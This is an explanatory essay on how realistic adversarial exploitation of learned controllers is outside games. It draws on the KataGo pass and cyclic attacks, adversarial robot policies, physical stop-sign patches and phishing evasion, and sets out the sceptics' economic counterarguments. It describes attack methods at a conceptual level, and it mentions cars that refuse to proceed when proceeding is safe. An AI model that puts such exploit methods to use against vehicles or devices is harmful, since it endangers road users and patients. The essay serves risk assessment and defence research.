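# Adversarial exploitation of AI in safety-critical systems: how realistic the threat is outside games

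## What it means to exploit a learned controller, and what happened in Go

A learned controller is a system whose decisions or actions come from a model trained on data or by trial and error, rather than from hand-written rules. Driverless cars rely on such models, as do some medical devices and some of the software that helps run infrastructure. In 2022, researchers trained a program that could reliably beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program was a poor player that lost to beginners, but it beat KataGo using only legal moves and without tampering with KataGo's code. The question is whether people could use unusual inputs or unusual opponents to make a car, a medical device or a power grid fail in the same way, and whether anyone could be harmed.

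An exploit here means a repeatable way of making a system fail that its designers did not foresee. The adversary is the person or program that tries to cause the failure, and the victim is the system under attack. The adversary uses permitted inputs, which are anything a person can put before a system without breaking into it, such as a move in a game, a manoeuvre in traffic, an object or a sign.

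Developers mostly report average-case performance, which is how well a system does in the situations it usually meets. Worst-case performance is how well it does in the situations it handles worst, which are the ones an adversary looks for. Go seemed a likely place for strong average-case performance to carry over to the worst case. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that they chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, since it plays far above human level and learned a game in which the opponent is always trying to win.

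### How KataGo learned, and how its opponent learned

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones, and removes it from the board, by filling the last empty point, or "liberty", next to it. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

KataGo combines a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses those numbers to play out possible continuations before choosing a move. The program's strength depends on the amount of search, measured in "visits" per move (roughly, positions examined). The team estimates that KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player without any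 search and becomes superhuman somewhere past 128 visits.

The network learned through self-play, in which the program plays millions of games against itself. After each batch, its developers adjust the network to better match the moves the search preferred and better predict the winner. Because the opponent is always exactly as good as the learner, any weakness that is easy to find tends to lead to losses and disappear. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but actual training runs have no such guarantee. They can cycle through the same strategies if the game contains rock-paper-scissors relationships, and they tend to neglect positions that neither copy of the program steers towards.

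Wang and colleagues replaced self-play with what they call victim-play. They froze a copy of KataGo and had a new program, the adversary, play against it repeatedly, learning only from its own moves. The result is an adversarial policy, a strategy trained only to make one particular victim fail. Freezing the victim simplifies the mathematics considerably, because an opponent that can't adapt and always follows the same (possibly random) rule for choosing moves can be treated as part of the environment. The adversary then faces an ordinary one-player learning problem, which is to find the behaviour with the highest expected reward against this victim.

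Game theorists have a measure for how much there is to find. Write U(a, v) for the average result that an adversary's policy *a* gets against a victim's policy *v*, and V for the result that the adversary's side would get if both sides played perfectly. The exploitability of the victim is then

E(v) = maxₐ U(a, v) − V

Exploitability is how much better the best possible adversary does against a given victim than it could against perfect play. Nobody can compute the best adversary's result for Go, which has around 10¹⁷² possible positions. Any adversary that wins gives a lower bound on exploitability, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists.

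The adversary also searches before it moves, but the team changed how that search predicts the opponent's replies. Ordinary tree search predicts them with the program's own network, which makes sense if the opponent is a copy of the program. The adversary's search uses KataGo's network whenever it is KataGo's turn. One version takes the network's immediate choice, as if KataGo did no searching of its own. Another reruns KataGo's whole search at every such point, which takes more compute. The main results come from the first version.

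A program that starts from random play would lose to KataGo nearly every time and learn slowly, so the team used a curriculum. They first trained the adversary against an early, weak KataGo network (the developers publish the whole training history) and switched to a stronger one whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold. For the main attack, they then increased the amount of search the victim could use, up to 131,072 visits a move.

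Security researchers describe such a set-up with a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can do and wants. This attacker could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone with a copy of the program can, but could not read the network's internal weights. This is called grey-box access, meaning that the attacker can query the victim or has partial knowledge of it. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the victim's model. Papers define these terms differently, so a plain statement of what the attacker had is more informative than the label.

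### The pass attack

The first public version of the paper contained only one exploit. The adversary claims one corner of the board and leaves nearly all the rest to KataGo, but scatters some stones inside KataGo's area. KataGo's network rates the position as won, and KataGo passes. Once both sides have passed, the game ends and is scored.

Under the computer rules used, an empty region counts for a player only if it touches that player's stones alone. KataGo could capture the scattered stones if play went on, but they are still on the board when the game ends, so the empty space around them counts for neither player. The adversary's corner touches only its own stones, so it counts, and the adversary wins. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, its network predicted, on average, a win by about 134 points, when it was one move from losing by about 86.

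Many Go players were unimpressed, because two humans at the end of such a game would agree that the scattered stones are dead, remove them, and give KataGo the win. In their blog post *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) answer that the game was scored under the rules most common in KataGo's training, so KataGo did lose by the standard it was trained on. They also guess that the flaw lasted for years because it does not affect human play. If people had been able to win this way, somebody might have noticed.

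That answers the complaint about rules, but the attack is still narrow. It works very well against KataGo without search, but its success rate falls quickly once KataGo searches at all. Using the more compute-intensive model of its victim, the adversary won 87.8% of games when KataGo searched with 8 visits per move and 8% at 16. A hand-written patch that forbids KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result stopped the attack completely.

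### The cyclic attack

The researchers then repeated the procedure against the patched KataGo and got an adversary with a very different style. It first forms a small group of stones that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group with its own stones, which form a closed loop. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary encircles the loop from outside and then captures it. For most of such a game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. In one game that the team analysed in detail, a person with a few months' experience of Go might have found the saving move.

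Researchers have not settled why the network misjudges loops. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggests that information spreads through the network along connected stones and, on a loop, returns to its starting point with nothing to mark that it has already been there. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues found some evidence inside the network for a specific blind spot of this kind. When they broke the loop by changing a stone or two, leaving the position almost the same, a few channels deep in the network responded very differently. This is consistent with Wu's explanation but does not prove it.

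The results depend heavily on the version of the adversary and the settings of the victim, and reports of the case often mix them.

| Adversary | Share of KataGo's training compute | KataGo patched against passing? | KataGo's search, visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.13% | No | None | 99.9% of 1,048 games |
| Pass | 0.13% | Yes | None | 0 of 1,000 games |
| Cyclic, earlier version | 7.6% | Yes | 4,096 | 94% |
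| Cyclic, final version | 14.0% | Yes | None | 100% of 1,048 games |
| Cyclic, final version | 14.0% | Yes | 4,096 | 95.7% of 1,052 games |
| Cyclic, final version | 14.0% | No | 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| Cyclic, final version | 14.0% | No | 1 million | 82% of 50 games |
| Cyclic, final version | 14.0% | No | 10 million | 72% of 50 games |

The headline figure in the paper the team presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2023, "more than 97%", is the final adversary's win rate against an unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The blog post opens with figures that match the earlier version, 94 wins out of 100 for 8% of KataGo's training compute. Further down, it gives the final adversary's win rates as 100%, 96% and 72%, for 14% of the compute. Both accounts are correct, but "97% of games for 8% of the compute" would be wrong because it combines figures from different versions.

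All the compute shares are based on a lower bound for the compute used to train KataGo, so the true shares may be slightly smaller. A small share of that compute can still be a large amount. The final cyclic adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days to train on V100s, equivalent to about six years on a single GPU, though the team spread the work over many machines. The pass adversary took about 20 GPU-days.

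Search clearly helps the victim, but not enough to stop the attack. KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games at 10 million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. With samples of fifty, the drop in the attacker's win rate from 82% to 72% could easily be chance. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, each the last from which it could still have won, and gave it a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

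The cyclic attack matters more than the pass attack partly because of this resistance to search. It is also harder to fix, since no one has a simple rule that removes it. KataGo's developers added looped positions to its training in December 2022, but after the adversary was trained further, it won again, though less often and with more compute. The strongest reason is that the attack also worked against Go programs other than KataGo.

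### From one program to others, and to a person

Transfer means that an exploit found on one system works on another. Wang and colleagues tested the cyclic adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, on two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These win rates are low, but the adversary was still predicting its opponent's replies as though it faced KataGo, and the best human players would struggle to win even one game in a hundred against these programs.

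Attacks transferred unevenly even between versions of KataGo. One that worked against the strongest network also did well against a version from earlier in its training but poorly against a very early one, which suggests that each stage of training has its own weaknesses.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, did much better than the program. He studied the adversary's game records until he could carry out the cyclic attack himself, with no computer assistance during play. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then available on a public Go server, which had no connection to the team. He still won after giving it a head start of nine stones, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits a move. The blog post calls him an amateur, and he is not a professional, but the project's website, *Adversarial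 policies in Go*, lists his level as 6 dan, which is expert strength. Other players have since used the attack against the Go programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

So the machine had found an idea that a person could grasp and adapt without needing an exact sequence of moves. It took about a million training games to find, but a capable player could use it after looking at some of those games.

The adversary never became good at Go. Tony Wang, another of the researchers and a novice at the game, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the pass adversary by more than 250, according to the records in *Human games*. When the team let the public play the cyclic adversary on a server for a month, the adversary ended up with roughly a beginner's rank. These games are an imperfect test of its strength because it kept modelling its human opponents as KataGo. Still, the adversary beats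 KataGo, KataGo beats every human, and novices beat the adversary, so a single ranking by general strength can't account for all three results.

### Robots that fall over, and AlphaZero

Victim-play is older than the Go result. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tested it in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) on simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play to compete in simple sports. In one of these, a runner has to cross a line and a blocker has to stop it. The ordinary blocker succeeded in 47% of episodes. The adversarial blocker succeeded in 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner failed to reach the line even though it could have gone past. The adversaries trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as their victims.

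To find out how the adversary won, the researchers "masked" the runner by fixing the reading it received of its opponent's position. Against the ordinary blocker, the masked runner did worse than before and lost 78% of the time. Against the adversary, it won 99% of the time. The adversary had been winning by influencing what the runner observed, without physically obstructing it.

The effect was not universal. In a sumo game, where falling over means losing at once, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45%, less than ordinary opponents managed. (Gleave and colleagues describe their access as black-box, because they never saw the victim's weights. They could play against it without limit, though, which makes it grey-box in the sense used above.)

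Most strange behaviour does no harm to a well-trained system, and finding the rare kind that does takes a directed search. In the sumo and runner games, robots that moved at random or lay completely still won less than 1% of the time, although they won 30% to 50% of the time in a penalty shoot-out. In Go, simple hand-written strategies, such as playing around the edge of the board or mirroring the opponent, sometimes worked against KataGo when it played without search, but did badly once it had as few as four visits a move.

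DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, got a similar result against AlphaZero, the program whose training recipe KataGo follows. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that learns a best response to a given agent. According to Wang and colleagues, this attack won 90% of Go games against AlphaZero without search and 65% when AlphaZero had 800 visits a move. That version of AlphaZero has never played a human or KataGo, so its strength has to be inferred. Estimates range from the level of a top-300 human player to slightly above the best.

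Gleave and colleagues take the two results together as strong evidence that the AlphaZero approach is intrinsically vulnerable, and they advise against deploying AI in any security-critical setting for now. The claim about AlphaZero has good support, but the advice is an extrapolation, because every system in these experiments played a game and Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

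### Four routes to failure

Outside games, a person who wants a learned controller to fail has four broad ways to go about it.

One way to exploit a learned controller is to behave in a certain way near it. For example, a driver can cut in, a pedestrian can linger at the kerb, or a trader can place a run of orders. This method is the most similar to the Go attack because it works in a closed loop, where each action the system takes changes what it senses next and the adversary can respond.

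An attacker can also place an object or a sign in the scene. The best-known tool for this is the adversarial example, an input optimised to make a model misread it, such as a pattern of stickers on a road sign. A wrong output from one model (a component-level effect) does not guarantee that the whole vehicle or device will do something wrong (a system-level effect), because that also depends on what surrounds the model.

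The remaining routes are to interfere with the sensors using special equipment, for instance by jamming a radio signal or shining a laser into a camera, or to break into the software. Engineers and security specialists already treat these as attacks. They are useful mainly as a comparison, because a rational attacker will break in if that is easier than finding an exploit.

Behaviour and objects are the only permitted inputs, and the Go result is far more relevant to attacks that use them than to attacks on sensors or software. Much of the earlier research on attacking learned controllers does not fit this division well, because it let the attacker edit the victim's camera image pixel by pixel. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, points out that such access is rarely possible. Other drivers can affect what a car's camera captures, but they can't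 add noise to arbitrary pixels or make a building disappear. In the robot experiments, the adversary could act only by moving its body in a space it shared with the victim, and in the Go experiments it could act only by playing stones.

The word "legal" becomes ambiguous when the Go result is applied to driving. In Go, a legal move is one that the rules of the game allow. On a road, "legal" might mean physically possible or lawful, and many possible actions are unlawful. Stepping in front of a moving car is usually unlawful, and putting stickers on a stop sign is an offence in most places, although it is easy and involves no hacking. Standing on the pavement in an odd costume is lawful. "Permitted input" covers all three, since the machine will receive them whether or not the law allows them. The law mostly affects who would be willing to try them.

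### What Go gave the attacker

The Go experiments were generous to the adversary in ways that the world may not be.

The final cyclic adversary could replay without limit. It played about a million games during training, each from a clean start, and most of the early ones were hopeless. Nobody can run a million rehearsals against a real car on a real street. An attacker with a good simulator and a copy of the car's software might come close, but both are hard to get. Pelrine's games make this less reassuring, because the rehearsals are needed only once. If people can understand the exploit, whoever finds it can pass it on.

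The victim was also frozen. KataGo's network did not change while the adversary trained, so its weaknesses stayed in place. Of the adversary's advantages, this is probably the least artificial. Gleave and colleagues observe in the robot paper that makers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining does not introduce new faults. A fleet of identical cars, for example, runs many copies of the same frozen model between software updates.

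Go also has exact rules, and both players can see the exact position of every stone. The adversary trained in the same environment in which it later played, whereas a strategy from a driving simulator has to work despite weather, worn tyres, bystanders and sensor readings that vary slightly each time. Go is also a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so a perfect player cannot be exploited and a losing player has made a mistake somewhere. Driving is different, as the robot paper notes in passing, because road users mostly have to cooperate and even the best possible driver may be exploitable. If a car brakes for every person who steps out, someone who keeps stepping out can hold it up all day, and it would be odd to call its braking an error. This is called a forced stop, in which a cautious machine refuses to proceed although it could do so safely. It needs separate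 treatment from a crash because the harm is different and making the machine bolder may not be an improvement.

Finally, the adversary could lose without consequence. It began by playing at random, lost nearly every game, and learned from the losses. Even the finished version gives up most of the early game to set up its trap, and if the trap fails, it only loses a game. Someone who tries the equivalent on a lorry at motorway speed may not get a second attempt, and if they do it in front of the lorry's cameras, they will be recorded.

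## The case that the threat is realistic

The researchers who beat KataGo see their result as a warning about systems more important than Go programs. Wang and colleagues write that similar failures in autonomous vehicles or automated trading could have "dire consequences". Gleave and colleagues add critical infrastructure, where bad actors have a reason to look for weaknesses. Government bodies have since made parts of the same argument. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, that machine learning remains open to attacks that cause "spectacular failures". The authors, who include staff of the American and British governments' AI institutes, expect such failures to become more likely as systems meet more adversaries, and more harmful as the stakes rise. Some of their examples come from driving, such as altered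 images that made a model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

Put together from these works, the argument has five premises:

1. A system can perform very well on average and still fail badly in its worst situations.
2. An adversary chooses the situation, so a good safety record in ordinary use does not limit what an adversary can achieve.
3. An exploit may be simple enough for a person to carry out.
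4. An exploit that someone finds on one system may work on others.
5. Every vehicle or device that runs the same model has the same weakness.

If all five premises hold, one successful search could give many people a method that works against many machines, and the machines' safety record in ordinary use might not reveal the weakness. The Go experiments support some of the premises much better than others.

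### Average and worst-case performance

The gap between average and worst-case performance is the most firmly established part of the argument, because a single example, Go, is enough to refute the idea that skill always brings robustness. David Wu, KataGo's creator, accepts the distinction. In 2024, Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* quoted him as calling strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". When Wang and colleagues presented their work at ICML, they applied the point to self-driving cars, automated traders and autonomous weapons, where they argued that being superhuman most of the time doesn't matter if a system can sometimes fail catastrophically.

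Human drivers have worst cases too, so the premise needs a standard for which failures count. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024), a follow-up by much of the same team, proposes that a program should make no mistakes that people could easily correct, and that no adversary trained with little compute should be able to beat it reliably. KataGo meets neither requirement. For a car, the first would mean not crashing where an ordinary driver would have coped. A crash caused by a brick dropped from a bridge would not count against the car, because a human driver would have crashed too.

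Tseng and colleagues also argue that Go should be one of the easier settings in which to achieve robustness. They add two reasons to those that made KataGo look like a hard target. The adversary has only a limited set of moves each turn, and Go involves no fundamental conflict between playing well and being hard to exploit. They tried three defences, and new adversaries beat all of them. They conclude that if researchers can't make a program robust under these conditions, doing so will probably be harder still in open-ended, real-world uses.

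The researchers' own results help to explain why that inference is weaker than it looks. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which seemed a possible cause of its failure to recognise loops. The team therefore trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, but it was vulnerable to the same attack. This leaves self-play as a likely cause, although the researchers don't rule out a problem with deep learning in general. If self-play is the cause, the result is quite informative about driving software that learns by playing against itself in a simulator, but less so about a model that learns to recognise pedestrians from labelled photographs.

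Some evidence for the premise does not depend on Go. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, examines vehicles, medical robots and the power grid. It finds that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because they rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. The report contrasts a leading image-recognition model, which labels 97% of benchmark pictures correctly, with a common requirement that a safety-critical system err no more than once in a billion times. The comparison is rough, because a wrong label is a component-level error and the requirement applies to the whole system. The report concludes that engineers must design systems that stay safe when a component fails.

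More recent statements support the same view, though they are mostly about reliability. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats the 0.1% of cases a system fails as more informative than its 99.9% success rate, because a safety claim has to rule out those failures. The New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, argues that benchmark scores have improved without the guarantees that safety-critical work requires. It also expects the lack of guarantees to keep limiting the use of machine learning in such work, which would leave an adversary with fewer targets.

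### What an ordinary safety record can show

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet of driverless cars covers 4 million miles a week and encounters a certain awkward situation once every 10 million miles in ordinary traffic, or 0.4 times a week. An attacker who stages the situation ten times a day adds 70 encounters a week. If the cars handle it safely 99 times out of 100, they fail about once every five years in ordinary traffic, but about once every ten days under attack.

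A company might reply that its cars have driven a very long way without any such failure. A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* independent random trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A fleet that has driven 300 million miles without a particular kind of crash therefore probably has fewer than one per 100 million miles. By the same rule, it would take three billion trials without a failure to show an error rate below one in a billion.

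The rule assumes that future trials come from the same mix of situations as past ones, and an adversary changes the mix. Write P(s) for the chance that a mile of ordinary driving brings situation *s*, and f(s) for the chance that the car fails when it does. The overall failure rate per mile is then roughly

p = Σ P(s) f(s)

This is an average, weighted by how often each situation comes up, and the 3/n rule bounds only that average. The adversary wants a situation where f(s) is high and doesn't care how small P(s) is, provided that the situation can be staged. A situation that almost never arises by itself adds almost nothing to the average, so a car that would always fail in it could still have no failures on record.

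How much the record reveals about a chosen situation depends on whether traffic has already produced it. The invented fleet, after 300 million miles without a failure, illustrates the difference:

| How often the situation arises in ordinary traffic | Expected encounters in 300 million miles | What the clean record shows about this situation | Failures a week that 70 stagings could still cause |
|---|---|---|---|
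| Once in 10 million miles | 30 | The car probably fails less than 10% of the time | Up to about 7 |
| Once in 10 billion miles | 0.03 | Practically nothing | Up to 70 |
| Never, unless someone stages it | 0 | Nothing | Up to 70 |

A long record therefore offers some protection against exploits that resemble common accidents, but none against an object that someone has optimised to fool one model, because ordinary traffic is unlikely to have contained that object.

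KataGo's history fits the lower rows of the table. Gleave and colleagues note that the looped groups behind the cyclic attack rarely occur in games between people, but that an opponent can create them reliably. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they did.

Mathematical proof can't currently make up for the missing evidence. Vassilev and colleagues contrast machine learning with modern cryptography, where designers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. No comparable proofs exist for the learning algorithms in wide use, so engineers adopt defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

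The selection argument is arithmetic, so it applies to any system, but whether an attacker can stage the bad situation depends on the sector. In Go, the adversary chooses half the moves in every game. On a road, staging the situation ten times a day would require the right cars to keep coming past, other traffic to stay out of the way, and the operator to neither notice the attacks nor change the software.

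### Exploits that people can learn and reuse

The Go attacks also show that an exploit can be simple enough for a person to use. Kellin Pelrine learned the cyclic attack from game records and used it without a computer's help. Tseng and colleagues report that a human expert could also reproduce attacks on versions of KataGo that had trained against the exploit, and on the new transformer program, so the weakness extends beyond a single network.

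In their talk, Wang and colleagues point out that AlphaGo and its successors had been known for more than six years before automated search found the cyclic attack. They suspect that future systems will also have failures that people can't easily find without AI. Fewer people can exploit such failures at first, because someone with the skill and computing power has to do the search, but it only has to be done once.

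One exploit that a person can use doesn't show that people can use most exploits, and Pelrine is an expert player. In driving, the skill an attack requires probably depends on whether it uses a manoeuvre or an object. A manoeuvre may need good timing near a moving car, while someone can put up a printed pattern without any skill or knowledge of why it works. The difficulty is that the pattern has to keep working from different distances and in different light.

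The evidence that attacks transfer between systems is weaker. Without further training, the adversary trained against KataGo won only a few per cent of its games against two other superhuman programs. It won 2.5% against the transformer program, which searched with 512 visits a move. After more training against the transformer program, an adapted adversary won 78% of games, even though the program now searched with 65,536 visits. Only the general idea of attacking a loop transferred well.

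Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could develop an exploit on an open system and use it against a closed one, whose developers keep the model private. Go provides some support for this, because the cyclic attack works against FineArt and Golaxy, which are both closed. Keeping a model private is therefore not a sufficient defence. But strong Go programs have a lot in common. They play the same game on the same board, and most are trained in a similar way. Two carmakers may use different sensors, maps and training data, and a hospital device has little in common with either company's cars. We can't infer from Go how well an exploit would transfer between products in another industry, so somebody has to test that on the products themselves.

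### One model in every vehicle

An exploit that works on one copy of a model is likely to work on the others, even if it never transfers to a competitor's product. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of human drivers would misread an altered sign. An attacker who puts it up can expect to fool about ten drivers in every thousand, but can't tell in advance which ten. Now suppose that a thousand cars run the same driving model, and that there is a 1% chance that this model misreads the sign. The expected number of failures is still ten, but usually no car fails, and occasionally nearly all of them do. The attacker can also find out which will happen by trying the sign on one car, and can design another sign if the car reads it correctly.

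Real copies would not behave quite so uniformly, because each car approaches at its own speed and angle and has slightly different sensor readings. Go gives some reason to think that an exploit can survive such variation. The cyclic adversary faced the same network in every game, but it won nearly all of them even though the games differed.

A similar failure has also recurred on the road, although no adversary caused it. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) describes 11 crashes between 2018 and 2021 in which Tesla cars using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit stationary emergency vehicles. The pattern suggests a shared weakness but does not prove one, because a list of crashes leaves out the cars that passed safely, and the drivers were supposed to be watching the road.

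An attacker who knows how to fool every car in a fleet that shares a model still has to put the deceptive sign or manoeuvre in front of each one. Causing a thousand simultaneous crashes would therefore take many accomplices or remote access to the cars, which would usually mean hacking them. But one failure at a single large installation may affect everyone who depends on it. According to an expert comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, catastrophe remains possible if fragile AI components underpin critical national infrastructure or defence systems "without fallback mechanisms". Another comment was that better validation and engineering should make most harms from unreliable AI less severe. Both outcomes depend on the system around the model, which the Go experiments could not test because the program's move was the final action.

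## The case that the threat is overstated or misplaced

Sceptics assess the threat by looking at the system around the model. They rarely deny that someone can fool a model, but they doubt that doing so would give an attacker much that cruder methods wouldn't. The opposite view is still common in research on automated driving. Yan and Yin's (2025) review of a decade of work, *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, calls adversarial examples "a huge risk".

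### A stop sign seen from a moving car

By 2017, researchers had shown that a printed adversarial image could still fool a model that saw it through a camera. But they had taken their photographs from close by, whereas a car sees a sign from a changing distance and angle. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested whether the effect persists as a car approaches a sign in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*.

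Researchers altered pictures of stop signs so that YOLO, a widely used object detector, would miss them. They printed the pictures on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to a few metres from a full-sized sign. At 0.5 metres, the most effective of their three methods cut the detection rate from 65% for unaltered signs to 29%. At 1.5 metres it made almost no difference (28% against 27%). The team also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. In one case the detector mistook an altered sign for a sports ball, but only in two frames. They concluded that a car could protect itself by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

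The experiment was less reassuring than the paper's title. At 1.5 metres the detector also missed most of the unaltered signs, so a majority vote over those frames would often have missed a genuine sign. Against a second model, which only classified signs, one type of pattern worked better from further away. The team also acknowledged that their method wasted effort on irrelevant parts of the detector's output. They left open whether someone could design a pattern that works under most viewing conditions. They thought that if no one could, adversarial examples might become "a curiosity with little practical impact".

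Five months later, three of the same researchers reported such a design in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). Their patterns fooled two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster RCNN, across whole video sequences in digital tests. They also made physical objects that fooled the detectors. The patterns required large changes to the image, so an attack may have to be conspicuous, but a changing viewpoint is not a general defence.

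### What an attacker would bother to do

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticised a large body of work on defending models against tiny changes to images, and asked whether anyone who wanted to cause harm would use such changes. They examined the usual examples given to justify the work, including stop signs, face recognition and cheque fraud, and found that the attacker typically had an easier method or no reason to keep the change small. Their best-known illustration is a photograph of a stop sign that has fallen over. Knocking down a sign takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works in any light and from any angle.

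Their criticism is narrower than it is often taken to be. They define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, and they take spammers, malware authors and phone thieves seriously. They also collected pictures that ordinary users had posted after fooling an app that recognises hot dogs, including one of a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

The paper includes a reply from one co-author, Ian Goodfellow, who disagreed with part of its argument. His colleagues held that a model with more errors should be easier to attack, so a defence that raises the ordinary error rate probably makes a system less secure. Goodfellow answered that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them reliably and use them against other models. The Go result, four years later, fits his account better, because KataGo made few mistakes that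 mattered against human players, but one of them was highly repeatable.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) studied what attackers do in practice. A gradient measures how small changes to an input would alter a model's output, and many published attacks rely on calculating it. The researchers searched a database of over 1,600 AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then examined web pages that had confused a security company's phishing detector, which looks for fake login pages. The detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain in July 2022, and the researchers went through about 4,600 of them to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. Most of the tricks were simple, such as blurred logos, cropped images and altered company names.

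Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) admit that they can't be sure how the attackers designed these pages. Asked whether real attackers compute gradients, they answered in their conference presentation, "We cannot prove it (yet)". The sample also contained only pages that had left the detector uncertain, so an attack that made the detector confidently accept a fake page would not have appeared in it.

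*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) gives a different reply, that an attacker could find a model's failures by trial and error, without gradients. The Go researchers did not use KataGo's gradients either. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore cast doubt on whether real attackers use gradients, but the phishing pages they report are good evidence that people exploit learned systems through permitted inputs, with some success.

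### The sceptics in 2025 and 2026

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) give the fullest recent defence of the sceptical view in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They argue on economic grounds that most organisations shouldn't pay for a robust model, meaning one that outsiders can't easily subvert, because such models cost more to train and usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

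Their calculation compares an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust one of accuracy A − z, when a share p of all inputs comes from attackers. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model makes mistakes at the same rate on attacks as on other inputs. If all mistakes cost the same, and training costs nothing extra, the robust model is worthwhile only when

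z < pA

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to match it overall. If attacks are rarer, that minimum is higher.

The result depends heavily on the equal costs. If a mistake caused by an attacker costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the same assumptions give

z < kpA / (1 − p + kp)

With k at 100 and the other numbers unchanged, the robust model could be nearly 48 percentage points less accurate and still be the better choice. Raff and colleagues accept that the harm from the two kinds of error may differ by orders of magnitude. The right value of k for a car is unclear. Hitting a pedestrian is equally bad whether or not someone planned it, but many ordinary mistakes are harmless, such as labelling a bin as a postbox, and an attacker would look for harmful ones.

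Their own risk ratings also do not rule out the threat. They consider it impractical to fool a model with methods that require complete knowledge of it, but rate attacks that need only partial or minimal knowledge as "Realistic". These ratings are based on their judgement and describe an average company. They also find robust methods useful where a determined adversary can take a deployed product apart to study its model, which may be possible with a privately owned car or a home medical device.

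The sceptical view has support at least for network intrusion detection, which monitors computer networks for break-ins. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient-based attacks impractical there because outsiders can't see a detector's gradients and detectors aren't designed for outsiders to query. It considers simple blind changes to network traffic the most practical attack. The paper doesn't test vehicles or medical devices.

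*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 industry practitioners and compared the assumptions behind the six most studied types of attack with how companies use AI. It found that all of them apply somewhere in practice, but that research is "often too generous with the attacker" because it assumes access to information that outsiders seldom have.

Four separate arguments run through this literature, and each could turn out to be wrong without affecting the others.

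### Saboteurs have simpler means

An attacker in Go can only play moves, but someone who wants to cause a crash can remove a sign or drop something on the road. Similarly, Raff and colleagues point out that falsifying a patient's record is easier than subtly altering a scan to mislead a diagnostic model.

Whether an exploit is cheaper than crude sabotage depends on how often the attacker intends to strike. Suppose that finding an exploit costs S, each use of it costs e, and each act of crude sabotage costs c. The exploit becomes cheaper after S / (c − e) uses, provided that e is less than c. Knocking over a sign costs so little that an exploit may never become cheaper, even if someone else has already paid to find it.

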